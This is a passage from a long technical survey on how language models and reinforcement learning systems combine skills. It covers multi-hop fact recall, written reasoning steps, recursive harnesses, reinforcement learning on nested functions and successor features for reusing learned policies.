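Something similar happens in models trained on ordinary text. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) describes an experiment in which Biran and colleagues copied a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one, giving the network another chance to use it. This produced the right answer to up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong.

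If the fact is in the wrong layers, one remedy is to use the same layers twice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a looped network, which runs its input through a block of layers and then the result through the same block again. It correctly answered 97% of questions where the second fact was isolated and 84% where both were. With facts in natural language, the figures were 79% and 66%.

Venuto and Venuto kept the standard network and changed the training data. They showed the network each fact a second time, with a blank token in front to move it to the position of a question's second hop, but added no new two-hop examples. Accuracy on combinations of isolated facts rose from near zero to perfect. This worked only if the practised facts also appeared in the new position and the training still included two-hop examples made from them. Ordinary text presumably puts many facts in varied positions,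 which may partly explain why large models succeed as often as they do. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also traces the gap to pretraining. It reports that a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters scored 94% on single-hop questions and about 1% on questions with two or three hops.

These remedies may be fragile. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that such studies usually train a network to predict only the final answer, while real language models are trained to predict every token. They built an invented world and withheld a set of its entities from the two-hop examples. A standard transformer and two looped designs all correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions about those entities under either training method. The simple loop may have failed because the training included only two to four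 combinations per fact, compared with about seven in the experiment where looping worked.

Zhang and Chen then designed networks that give the second loop the bridge in the same form the network uses for input words. Two of their three versions scored 98% or more when trained on answers alone. When trained on every token, the best version peaked at 78% on average and then got worse, ending anywhere between 14% and 86%. The decline came from the second hop, although the network could still recall both facts.

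### In written steps

Writing the bridge down does outside the network what Zhang and Chen's design does inside it. If the model writes "The author is John Boyne" before it answers, these words become part of the input, so Boyne's name is available from the first layer of the next pass. The model then faces a single-hop question of a familiar form, which the layers that store Boyne's birthplace can resolve. Writing also removes the limit on the number of hops, because each written result is followed by a new pass.

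Models trained to reason at length do better on such questions than comparable models without that training. When Khandelwal and Pavlick allowed such models 2,000 tokens of reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini had a compositionality gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. Khandelwal and Pavlick note that o4-mini's improvement is hard to explain because OpenAI hasn't published how the model works.

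The best-known argument that written steps aren't enough comes from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks that can be made larger without changing their rules. The tasks were long multiplication, a logic puzzle in which clues determine who lives in which house and what they own, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without taking any two that are next to each other in the list. The researchers drew each solution as a graph, with a node for every intermediate result and arrows showing which earlier results it depends on.

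Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on larger ones. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59% of the time. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at the sizes in its training data but did badly on larger ones, even when the training examples included every written step. Training far beyond the point where accuracy had levelled off, at a cost of about $50,000, didn't help either.

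The researchers concluded that the models were matching familiar fragments of a computation instead of applying the rules. The partial computations in problems a model got right had appeared more often in its training data than those in problems it got wrong. The models also picked up surface patterns, such as the last digit of a product depending only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied. When the task was to multiply a four-digit by a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working.

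The first of these findings is only a correlation. A model that had learned the procedure but carried out well-practised steps more reliably would show the same pattern. The mistakes in the working are harder to explain this way, since a model that follows its own steps shouldn't reach the right answer from wrong ones so often. Joining familiar fragments is still a kind of recombination, which these models could do for problems like the ones they had practised but not for larger ones. The results also describe models from 2023, and the researchers report having limited computing power and limited access to GPT-4.

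### How errors build up

Long tasks are hard even for a model that has learned every rule. As in the earlier example of the kitchen robot's twenty-step job, the chance of completing a task is pⁿ, where p is the chance that a step succeeds and n is the number of steps. At 99% per step, the chance of success is about 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. At 99.9%, it is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues on this basis that small gains on short tests don't mean progress is slowing.

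The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout, that errors are independent, and that nothing ever repairs them. Dziri and colleagues also considered what happens when a later step can put a wrong result right. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong and c the chance that a step repairs an earlier error. The probability sₙ of having a correct result after n steps is then

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

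The first term covers results that were correct and stay correct, and the second covers wrong results that the model repairs. If c is zero, the probability of success after n steps is pⁿ with p = 1 − ε, so it keeps falling as the task gets longer. If c is above zero, the probability settles at c/(c + ε). With an error rate of 1% and a 10% chance of repair at each step, that is about 91%, however long the task is.

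Dziri and colleagues treated c as the small chance that a wrong input happens to lead to the right output, so they predicted that long tasks would almost always fail. A model that checks its work can have a much higher c, for example by repeating a multiplication with a different method or by running a program and reading the error message. This only works if the model can detect the mistake and undo it, and some mistakes, such as a kitchen robot spilling milk, can't be fully undone.

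Errors can also make later errors more likely, so that a model's success rate falls below pⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested models that were given the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that only the execution could go wrong. Larger models correctly carried out many more steps, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single step. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes once their input contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger didn't remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering reduced it.

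### Across several calls

Another way to protect later steps is to control the model's input. The harness, the software around a language model, determines what goes into each call and what happens to the output. A simple harness adds every action and result to one transcript and gives the model the whole transcript each time. As the task goes on, the input gets longer and less like anything the model was trained on.

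A different harness could answer the Boyne question with two separate calls. The first call is used to find out who wrote the book, and the harness stores the answer. The second is used to find out where John Boyne was born, and its prompt doesn't mention the book. To count how many authors on a list of 5,000 books were born in Dublin, the harness can make the same two short calls for every book and tally the answers with ordinary code. This makes the task far larger without making any single call harder.

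*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a general harness of this kind. The harness keeps the user's text outside the model, in a programming environment. A root model first sees only basic information about the text, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code that splits the text, sends pieces to further model calls, and stores the results. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes how these calls are tracked as a stack of frames. Each call opens a new frame that contains only its own sub-question. When the call finishes, its frame is removed and only the answer returns to the call that made it.

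Zhang and colleagues at MIT studied why such harnesses help with unfamiliar tasks. They argue that a harness can make every call "locally in-distribution", meaning that the model gets an input it can already handle, even though the whole task is new. The exact input need not have appeared in training.

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The experiment compared four set-ups. The plain model read the entire text. Pi, a coding-agent harness, kept the text in a file and let the model call helper agents to read parts of it, but added their replies to a running transcript. The code-only harness let the model write programs but not call other models. The recursive harness let it write programs that call models. The table gives scores on the long versions, from 0 to 1, before and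 after training on a mixture of all six short tasks.

| Task | Increase in length | Plain model | Pi | Code only | Recursive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find marked passages | 64× | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.33 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| Follow links in a graph | 2–8× | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| Answer questions on long documents | 8× | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
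| Label short items and count them | 8× | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| Find pairs of labelled items | 4× | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
| Pick the best answer from a long list | 16× | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

The plain model often improved on the short tasks during training, but little of this carried over to longer ones, because the network itself had to process a much longer input. Its score on the first task means little, since those texts were far beyond its normal input limit. The code-only harness did well at following links, because the same program works for a graph of any size. It did badly at labelling, since ordinary code can't easily tell what a question is about.

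Pi had helper agents but often used them in ways that suited only short texts. For example, it learned to have helpers read a fixed portion of the data, or to write out long lists by hand. It was also limited to 30 turns. On the task of picking the best answer, it initially ran out of turns after reading about a fifth of the list, so the researchers added more guidance to its prompt. Pi's low scores may therefore partly reflect the limits they set. The recursive harness has a large lead on most tasks, but small differences in the table aren't reliable because five of the six test sets had only 20 to 50 items.

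For the recursive harness to succeed on a new task, the root model must break the task up in a way that still works, and the smaller calls must still give good answers. Zhang and colleagues express this as a lower limit on the score. If the best possible score is 1, then

score on new tasks ≥ 1 − ε₁ − ε₂ − ε₃

where ε₁ is the shortfall on the training tasks, ε₂ measures how much the root model's choices change on the new tasks, and ε₃ measures how much worse those choices work out there. If the three are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, the score is at least 0.80. The formula says nothing about whether ε₂ and ε₃ will be small on a particular task, so the researchers looked for evidence of that. The root model's programs on long tasks closely resembled successful ones from training. In the labelling task, where they could check the smaller calls, accuracy was about as high on long texts as on short ones.

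The same reasoning applies when the subject changes but the structure stays the same. In one test, the model trained on sorting questions by type, then had to sort messages from a spam data set in texts four times as long. In another, it trained on finding texts with a similar writing style, then had to find similar mathematics problems. In a third, it trained on opinions on Twitter and was tested on errors in chatbot transcripts. The recursive harness transferred best in all three. The plain model did poorly on the new subjects, even though its training scores had risen about as much as the harness's.

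Transfer was much weaker when the structure changed too. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the six short tasks raised the recursive harness's average score from 15.3 to 22.3 out of 100 with the Qwen3 model, but only from 46.1 to 48.5 with a stronger one, Qwen3.8-27B. The weaker model had learned to rely more on code and make fewer calls to other models. Training the stronger model on artificial tasks with the same structure as the benchmarks raised its score to 58.5. For that training, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 work out a suitable way to break up each kind of task, so the model didn't have to discover the method itself.

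Their last experiment shows how far success on long tasks can fall below pⁿ. They took 87 tasks that the newly trained model solved 97.5% of the time and joined them at random into chains of four, with each solved task unlocking the next. If the tasks were independent, the model should have completed about 90% of the chains (0.975⁴), or more, since it had two attempts at each task. It completed 55.2%. The true success rate on single tasks may be a little below 97.5%, because the researchers chose tasks that the model had done well on, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The model worked through all four tasks in one growing transcript, although it had trained only on single tasks.

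The researchers then trained it to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, which raised the figure to 77.5%. Suggesting the handover in the prompt, without the training, lowered the figure to 47.2%. The original Qwen3.8-27B solved only 57.7% of the single tasks, and its completion rate fell from 19.3% to 9.9% even with the handover training.

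## Learning to combine through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning made the recursive harness much better at splitting up long tasks, but the model could already write programs and call other models beforehand. The training may have taught the model a new way to combine these skills, or only made it use an existing way more often. If reinforcement learning only strengthens combinations that a model already produces, what the model can do in new situations depends almost entirely on its earlier training.

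### How reward changes a model

In the experiments that follow, the model receives a problem and writes several answers, typically 8 or 16. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program scores each final result, usually 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. If its answers are all right or all wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem.

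Suppose a model uses some approach, such as working out the innermost function first, in a share q of its answers. Answers that use the approach succeed at rate a, other answers succeed at rate b, and the overall success rate is s. By Bayes' rule, the approach's share of the correct answers exceeds its share of all answers by

q(1 − q)(a − b) / s

Suppose a model uses an approach in 1% of its attempts, and that approach succeeds 50% of the time, while other attempts succeed 1% of the time. The approach then accounts for about 34% of the correct answers, so rewarding correct answers can quickly make a rare approach common. But if the model never uses the approach, rewards can't strengthen it. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* uses a result of this kind to explain how reward can pick out useful ways of combining skills.

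In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models' advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, and eventually the original models did as well or better. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve, without extending what they can solve.

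### Practising on pairs of functions

Yuan and colleagues suspected that this conclusion came from using problems that the models could already solve, which left them little to learn from reward. To know exactly which skills a model had, they wrote 25 string functions and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model each function's code and an input string, and the model reasoned its way to the output. The researchers kept the correct answers, removed the code from the questions, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting question-answer pairs. The model then had to recall what func_16 does from its name alone.

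They then split the functions into two groups. They trained the model further on functions from one group and tested it on combinations of functions from the other. The model had already learned every function in the test questions but had not been trained to combine any of them. The researchers trained two versions with reinforcement learning, one on single functions and the other on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)). They trained a third version on pairs by repeatedly fine-tuning it to predict its own correct answers token by token.

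| Practice | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single functions, reinforcement learning | under 25% | near 0% |
| Pairs, reinforcement learning | 64% | 27% |
| Pairs, fine-tuning on correct answers | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%, so some of what the model learned applied beyond pairs.

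Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly, given that it used correct answers to the same problems. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, saw a similar gap in a small transformer that rewrites strings of symbols using simple rules. They could check every step, and found that the fine-tuned model produced many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning concentrated on valid steps that the model could reuse. This is probably because fine-tuning copies all the working behind a correct answer, including faulty working that reached it by luck. Reinforcement learning also makes failed answers less likely, which discourages shortcuts that usually go wrong.

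Yuan and colleagues had another language model classify their model's mistakes on three nested functions. Before the second stage of training, their model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers, for example by analysing only one function. In more than a third, it misread how the functions fitted together. Practising single functions or fine-tuning on pairs barely changed this. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the combination, and its main mistake was getting a single function's output wrong.

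This failure was more common than the accuracy on single functions would suggest. The version that practised single functions got about 90% of them right. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would solve about 73% of problems with three functions (0.9³), but the version that practised pairs solved 27% of them. One possible explanation is that a nested function has to work on another function's output, which may be longer or stranger than the random strings of 3 to 10 characters in the original practice.

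On hard problems, the gap widened with more attempts. With five nested functions, a version that practised both single functions and pairs led the original model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On easier problems, the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found.

The ability also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models tested had learned basic Countdown skills through fine-tuning, but their reinforcement learning used only strings. On puzzles with three numbers, they scored about 17% with no reinforcement learning, 20% after practising single string functions and 35% after practice that included pairs. A model with the string practice but without the Countdown fine-tuning failed completely, so the ability to combine carried over only when the model already had the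 new task's basic skills. Practising pairs may also have helped more generally, by getting the model used to following longer reasoning to its end.

### Three levels of combination

Yuan and colleagues tested nested functions, but skills can also be combined in other ways. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues represent each task as a graph like those Dziri and colleagues used, with a skill applied at every node. This gives three levels of task structure.

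At the lowest level, a task repeats one skill in a chain, such as inserting a series of numbers into a list. At the middle level, the chain mixes different skills. Given the list [1, 2, 3], the model might have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the number at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from zero, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. At the highest level, the work splits into branches that later merge, so the model has to retrieve results it produced much earlier. An example is building a segment tree, a structure that stores summaries of longer and longer stretches of a list.

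He and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning, some on single operations and others on combined tasks. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but did little for combined tasks. Training on combined tasks greatly improved performance on them and kept accuracy on single operations about as high as training on those operations directly. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on chains of mixed skills.

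The gap between the two kinds of practice grew with the level. Practising single operations helped slightly with chains of one skill, hardly at all with chains of mixed skills, and made almost no difference on branching tasks. Accuracy on branching tasks quickly fell to near zero as problems got longer, even though the model carried out the single operations almost perfectly. Practising combined tasks helped much more with branching, but accuracy still dropped sharply with length.

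He and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on failure:

chance of failing a combined task ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single-skill practice problems, and C measures how well those problems cover the situations that arise during the combined task. For a task with T steps, C is at least T. If ε is 0.5% and a 20-step task has the same mix of situations as practice, the chance of failure is at most 10%. But if some kind of situation is ten times as common in the task as in practice, C is at least 200 and the upper limit on failure reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. When a task branches, several steps can be ready at once. Single-skill practice never includes such situations, so a low error rate there doesn't indicate how the model will behave in them.

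Going from combined tasks to single skills is easier because a combined task starts with a single application of a skill. If a mistake in that first step always ruins the final answer, a model that succeeds at combined tasks must rarely make one. It should therefore perform well on the single skill, at least for the kinds of input that combined tasks begin with.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* compares the two kinds of practice on Yuan's string functions. Kong, Liu and colleagues began with a model fine-tuned on worked solutions that used three functions at a time. This model solved 4.8% of unseen combinations of four. After equal amounts of reinforcement learning, it solved 14.8% if it had practised single functions and 42.6% if it had practised combinations of three. When the researchers left eight functions out of the reinforcement learning, practising them inside combinations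 restored the model's ability to use them in deeper combinations, but practising them in isolation did not.

Kong and colleagues also varied how much the combinations in the fine-tuning overlapped with those in the reinforcement learning. Models generalized best when there was no overlap, and worst when the fine-tuning had already covered every combination used in the reinforcement learning. Covering all the individual functions in the fine-tuning still helped. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on unseen combinations of three functions was 55% when the fine-tuning had covered every function, and 36% when it had omitted four.

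He and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a small test on calling outside software, where models trained on requests that needed one call did poorly on requests that needed several. But the calls were parallel, meaning none depended on another's result, so the test is better evidence for the advice to practise with combined requests than for any conclusion about g(f(x)).

### Where the first successes come from

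If practice on combined tasks is important, a model needs some way to start succeeding at them. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that reward alone did not provide one. They used arithmetic on 11 numbers, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and replaced the numbers with randomly assigned symbols so that the model couldn't rely on familiar sums. Some problems had several parts, with the answer to one appearing in the next.

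Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ordinary single-part problems, and another on those plus some two-part problems. They then used reinforcement learning to train both copies on problems with three to five parts. The copy that had seen two-part problems improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, even though it had the skills that each part required. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can extend an ability to combine skills but doesn't create one, and they acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan's result.

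The difference could come from how hard the first combined problems were. Yuan's model started with pairs and, given many attempts, could already solve a good share of them. Krishnamurthy's model had to start with at least three parts. A model that has never linked two parts will probably very rarely link three correctly, so with eight answers per problem, most problems would provide no reward. The notation may also have mattered, because Yuan's Llama model had almost certainly been trained on ordinary code with nested function calls, so func_2(func_16(x)) was a familiar form even though the functions were new.

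On this account, q was small in Yuan's experiment and close to zero in Krishnamurthy's. Repeating Krishnamurthy's experiment with reinforcement learning that starts on two-part problems could test this. If the copy that had never seen such problems learned to solve them and then moved on to longer ones, the conflict between the two results would largely disappear. If it still failed, model size or the earlier training would be a better explanation.

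In the rewriting experiments, Abdulsalam and colleagues found that reinforcement learning first made their model better at the simple rules. The model then began to merge them, replacing several consecutive rewrites with one step or carrying out independent rewrites together. It reused these merged steps on other problems and solved some that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. This also depended on earlier training, which had to organize the rules into procedures that the model could later shorten. Once a model can apply a merged step reliably, the step is effectively a new skill, so a system's stock of basic skills can grow through recombination.

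Developers can also supply easier combined problems themselves. In *Composition-RL* (2026), Xu and colleagues joined existing problems into harder ones whose answers a program could still check. A model can also produce its own training answers by solving the parts of a problem separately and combining the results. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), Shin, Chen and colleagues tested this method on small transformers. For example, a model found routes through single rooms, a program joined them into a route through several rooms, and the researchers trained the model to produce the whole route directly. They repeated this with larger and larger grids.

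The results depended heavily on how accurate the model was on single rooms at the start. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy eventually averaged 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms. One that began with 79.9% averaged only 19.4%, because its mistakes became part of its own training answers.

The rule for joining the parts can also be wrong. To add 1160 and 2245, a program might split each number in half, add 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, and join the results into 33105 instead of 3405. Training on such answers undid the early progress. Removing every sum with a carry across the join fixed this, and the model still learned to solve such sums, perhaps because it had learned to carry digits elsewhere.

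Filtering helped less when the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. The longest runs in 01111 and 11200 have four and two symbols, but joining the strings creates a run of six. If the researchers threw out all such cases, the training answers never included a run longer than those in the parts. Accuracy fell to almost zero when the run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either part. Correct training answers aren't enough if they leave out the patterns that make the larger problem different from its parts.

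Despite these problems, Shin and colleagues found that briefly training a model on its own answers could help reinforcement learning get started on tasks where the model rarely succeeded by chance. This fits the explanation of the conflict between Yuan's and Krishnamurthy's results, since a few imperfect examples may be enough to raise q above zero.

### Learning when to use a skill

In most of these experiments, the problem specifies which operations to perform. A robot that has to find something soothing for a sore throat must also choose which skills to use, and a model can learn at least simple choices of this kind from reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed this with two kinds of arithmetic problem. The model had to find either the result of applying a series of operations to a starting number, or the starting number that led to a given result. It could work forwards through the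 operations or backwards from the end. Either method could in principle solve both kinds, but working forwards suited the first and working backwards suited the second.

They fine-tuned models on solutions that used one method or both. The choice of method did not depend on the kind of problem. The table shows accuracy on longer problems before and after reinforcement learning on problems of that length.

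| Methods in the fine-tuning | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods quickly learned to match the method to the problem. It then kept getting better at carrying out each method, but more slowly. The models that knew only one method never developed the other. A heuristic based on whether the starting number is missing from the question would be enough to choose the right method, so the model with both methods didn't need to predict how well each would work.

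Countdown requires a harder choice because the solver can't tell directly from the puzzle which expression will reach the target. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three- and four-number puzzles. The trained models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles when given 32 attempts at each.

Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle built on the form A ÷ B + C, including its four-number extensions, to test new combinations separately from greater length. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to solve such puzzles, starting with the three-number form. Before training, it could write expressions of this form but almost never wrote them for puzzles that needed them, even with hundreds of times as many attempts. Training therefore seems to have taught it when to use a form it could already produce.

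Some forms of answer were much harder than others. The smallest model was right 88% of the time when its answer divided one pair of numbers by another, as in (A + B) ÷ (C − D), but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three, as in A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). To write the second form, a model has to commit to dividing A before it has written the expression that makes the division useful. Park and colleagues call this a "lookahead bottleneck" and consider it a fundamental barrier to combining skills. They didn't find it in a comparison that used supervised fine-tuning, so the difficulty doesn't come from the puzzles alone.

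Their results for larger models make the barrier look less fundamental. At 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the difficult division form rose to 80%, close to the 83% for its mirror image, in which a three-number expression comes first. For subtraction, accuracy was slightly higher on the form that should require more lookahead (86%) than on its mirror image (84%). The final expressions also don't show how the models found them. A model might recognize a promising form immediately, or it might try several in its written reasoning and calculate the result of each.

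### When a task needs a different kind of solution

Training on combined tasks helped less, and only modestly, when He and colleagues tested their models on tasks that also required skills the models had not practiced, such as working in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a formal problem.

Models did worse on both kinds of problem in OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems that tests new combinations of skills separately from new approaches. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills, without any problems that needed two skills together. The models often scored above 69% on the individual skills but almost always failed when a solution had to integrate both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of combined practice, and the asymmetry that He and colleagues found supports that explanation.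 On problems that called for an unfamiliar approach, the models' scores stayed near zero in most settings.

Some of the same researchers later got much better results with programming. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a box and give its exact position at a given time. The model practised six kinds of problem separately, including boxes that rotate, boxes that move, and balls that fall under gravity. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems with unseen combinations, such as a box that both moves and rotates, up from almost none before training.

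This seems to conflict with the finding that single-skill practice transfers poorly. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a programmer can often merge two pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning. The "single skills" were also quite large, and training on a large skill can include training on how to combine smaller ones. A program for a ball in a rotating box, for example, must move the ball, turn the box, detect collisions and work out the rebound, so the model had practised joining several operations in every problem.

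The model's accuracy stayed near zero on simulations that the researchers designed to need a different kind of solution. Special starting conditions produced unusual motion, such as a ball that bounces up and down forever without drifting sideways. Sun, Cao and colleagues believe that the model must discover a new regularity in the motion to solve these problems. That may not be necessary, because a fully correct general simulator should also handle these paths, so part of the failure may come from programs that were only approximately right. Accuracy also fell to single digits on the hardest versions of the familiar problems, which didn't need a new kind of solution.

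A separate experiment shows that reward can sometimes lead a model to a strategy it doesn't already have. Sun, Cao and colleagues used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for them. One kind of part in the language removes tape from the front and routes the robot by the colour removed, and another adds tape to the end. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a particular sequence of colours. The Qwen3 model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

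Rewarding only complete solutions had no effect, as expected when q is zero or close to it. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test case a program handled correctly. This soon stopped helping, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct, but it gave the model enough occasional successes to learn from. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. Almost nothing changed for about 450 training steps, and then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

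The puzzle instructions describe both kinds of part, so the model needed a new strategy for arranging them but not, strictly speaking, a new primitive. It found a strategy only because partial credit guided it. Practising a related family of puzzles, which involved matching repeated colour patterns, could replace partial credit, but practising an equally difficult family that treated the colours as binary digits could not. Partial credit failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the partial scores rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution.

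## Reusing learned policies for a new goal without planning

The reinforcement learning experiments used much the same measure of success throughout, such as a correct answer or a working program. For a robot in an office, the building and the robot's skills stay the same, but people want different things from it each day. The robot could search over world states for each new goal. It could also keep a summary of what each learned policy usually leads to, and compare the summaries when a new goal arrives.

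### From one stored number to several

Many reinforcement learning systems choose actions by their value, written Q. For a policy π, Q(s, a) is the total reward the system can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows π from then on. Later rewards count for less, because the calculation multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

A system with stored values chooses an action by looking up the value of each one and taking the highest, without simulating anything. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a predictive model, which a system can run forward to answer almost any question about the future if it has enough computing time. Looking up a stored value takes very little computation, but the value only measures how good an action is for the old goal, so all the values are out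 of date when the goal changes.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by storing the ingredients of the value separately. They start with a list of features, φ, which are things that can happen at each step and that someone might care about, such as picking up coffee or picking up mail. A goal is then a list of weights, w, with one weight per feature, and the reward at each step is φ · w (multiply each feature by its weight and add the results). The successor features of an action are the expected discounted amounts of each feature that follow it under a given policy:

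ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Since the weights are the same at every step, we can take them out of the sum, which gives Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w. A system that has stored ψ for an old policy therefore needs only a few multiplications to work out how well that policy would serve a new goal. The system learns ψ from experience and doesn't need a model of how the world works. It compares its prediction at one step with the features it then observes plus its discounted prediction for the next step.

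Generalized policy improvement is the rule for choosing an action from these predictions. The system calculates ψ · w for every available action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest result. It repeats the comparison at the next step.

Suppose a robot is at a junction in an office corridor. It has learned one policy for fetching coffee and another for fetching mail, and its features are (coffee, mail). Someone now asks for coffee but no mail, so w = (1, −1).

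| Policy followed afterwards | Next step | Coffee | Mail | Value for the new goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee | Left | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Coffee | Right | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Mail | Left | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Mail | Right | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

Each policy goes left on its own task, because 0.9 beats 0.7 for coffee and 0.9 beats 0.6 for mail. Perhaps the left corridor passes the mail room on the way to the nearest coffee machine. For the new goal, the highest value is 0.6, so the robot goes right, which it wouldn't have done by following either old policy. It can choose right because the coffee policy's predictions cover that step, even though the policy itself never takes it here.

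### What the guarantee covers

Barreto and colleagues prove that if the stored predictions are exact, the combined policy does at least as well on the new goal as every stored policy, from any starting situation. In the example, the robot will get at least 0.6 after going right, and it may get more because it can switch policies along the way.

The proof assumes that the world works as it did before and that the system can evaluate each old policy under the new goal. With successor features, this evaluation takes little computation, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of the features and the system has the weights or can estimate them from the rewards it receives. Carvalho and colleagues state the theorem for new goals that are weighted mixtures of the practised ones, but the original version doesn't need that condition.

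If the predicted values are wrong by up to ε, the guaranteed minimum falls by 2ε / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, errors of up to 0.05 would lower that minimum in the example from 0.6 to −0.4.

Doing no worse than the old policies is also a weak promise if none of them suits the new goal. A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × d + ε)

Here d is the distance between the new weights and those of the nearest goal the system has already solved, and φₘₐₓ is the largest size the features can have at one step. In the example, the nearest solved goal is coffee alone, (1, 0), so d = 1. If φₘₐₓ is 1, γ is 0.9 and the predictions are exact, the limit is 20. That limit is useless here because a robot that can collect only one coffee can't score more than 1. The theorem is more useful for showing that the limit shrinks as the system learns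 policies for goals closer to the new one.

In practice, the method does much better than this limit suggests. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a simulated building with four rooms, where an agent collected objects on its way to a target. The objects' values changed from one task to the next, over 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than twice as much reward per task as agents using an earlier method of reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as agents that learned without reuse.

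They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach four targets and tested it on eight others. Its performance on the test targets improved as it practised reaching the training targets. However, the system's features were the distances to all twelve targets, so it had also learned to predict distances to the test targets during training and lacked only policies for reaching them.

*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes a later test similar to the coffee and mail example. An agent on a grid of 100 squares learned one policy for seeking coffee and another for seeking food. When the goal became to seek coffee and avoid food, it immediately did fairly well, although it had never practised avoiding anything. An agent that learned this goal from scratch did very badly at first but eventually overtook the first agent. The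 combined policy is therefore a good starting point that further learning can improve.

### Joining pieces of old routes
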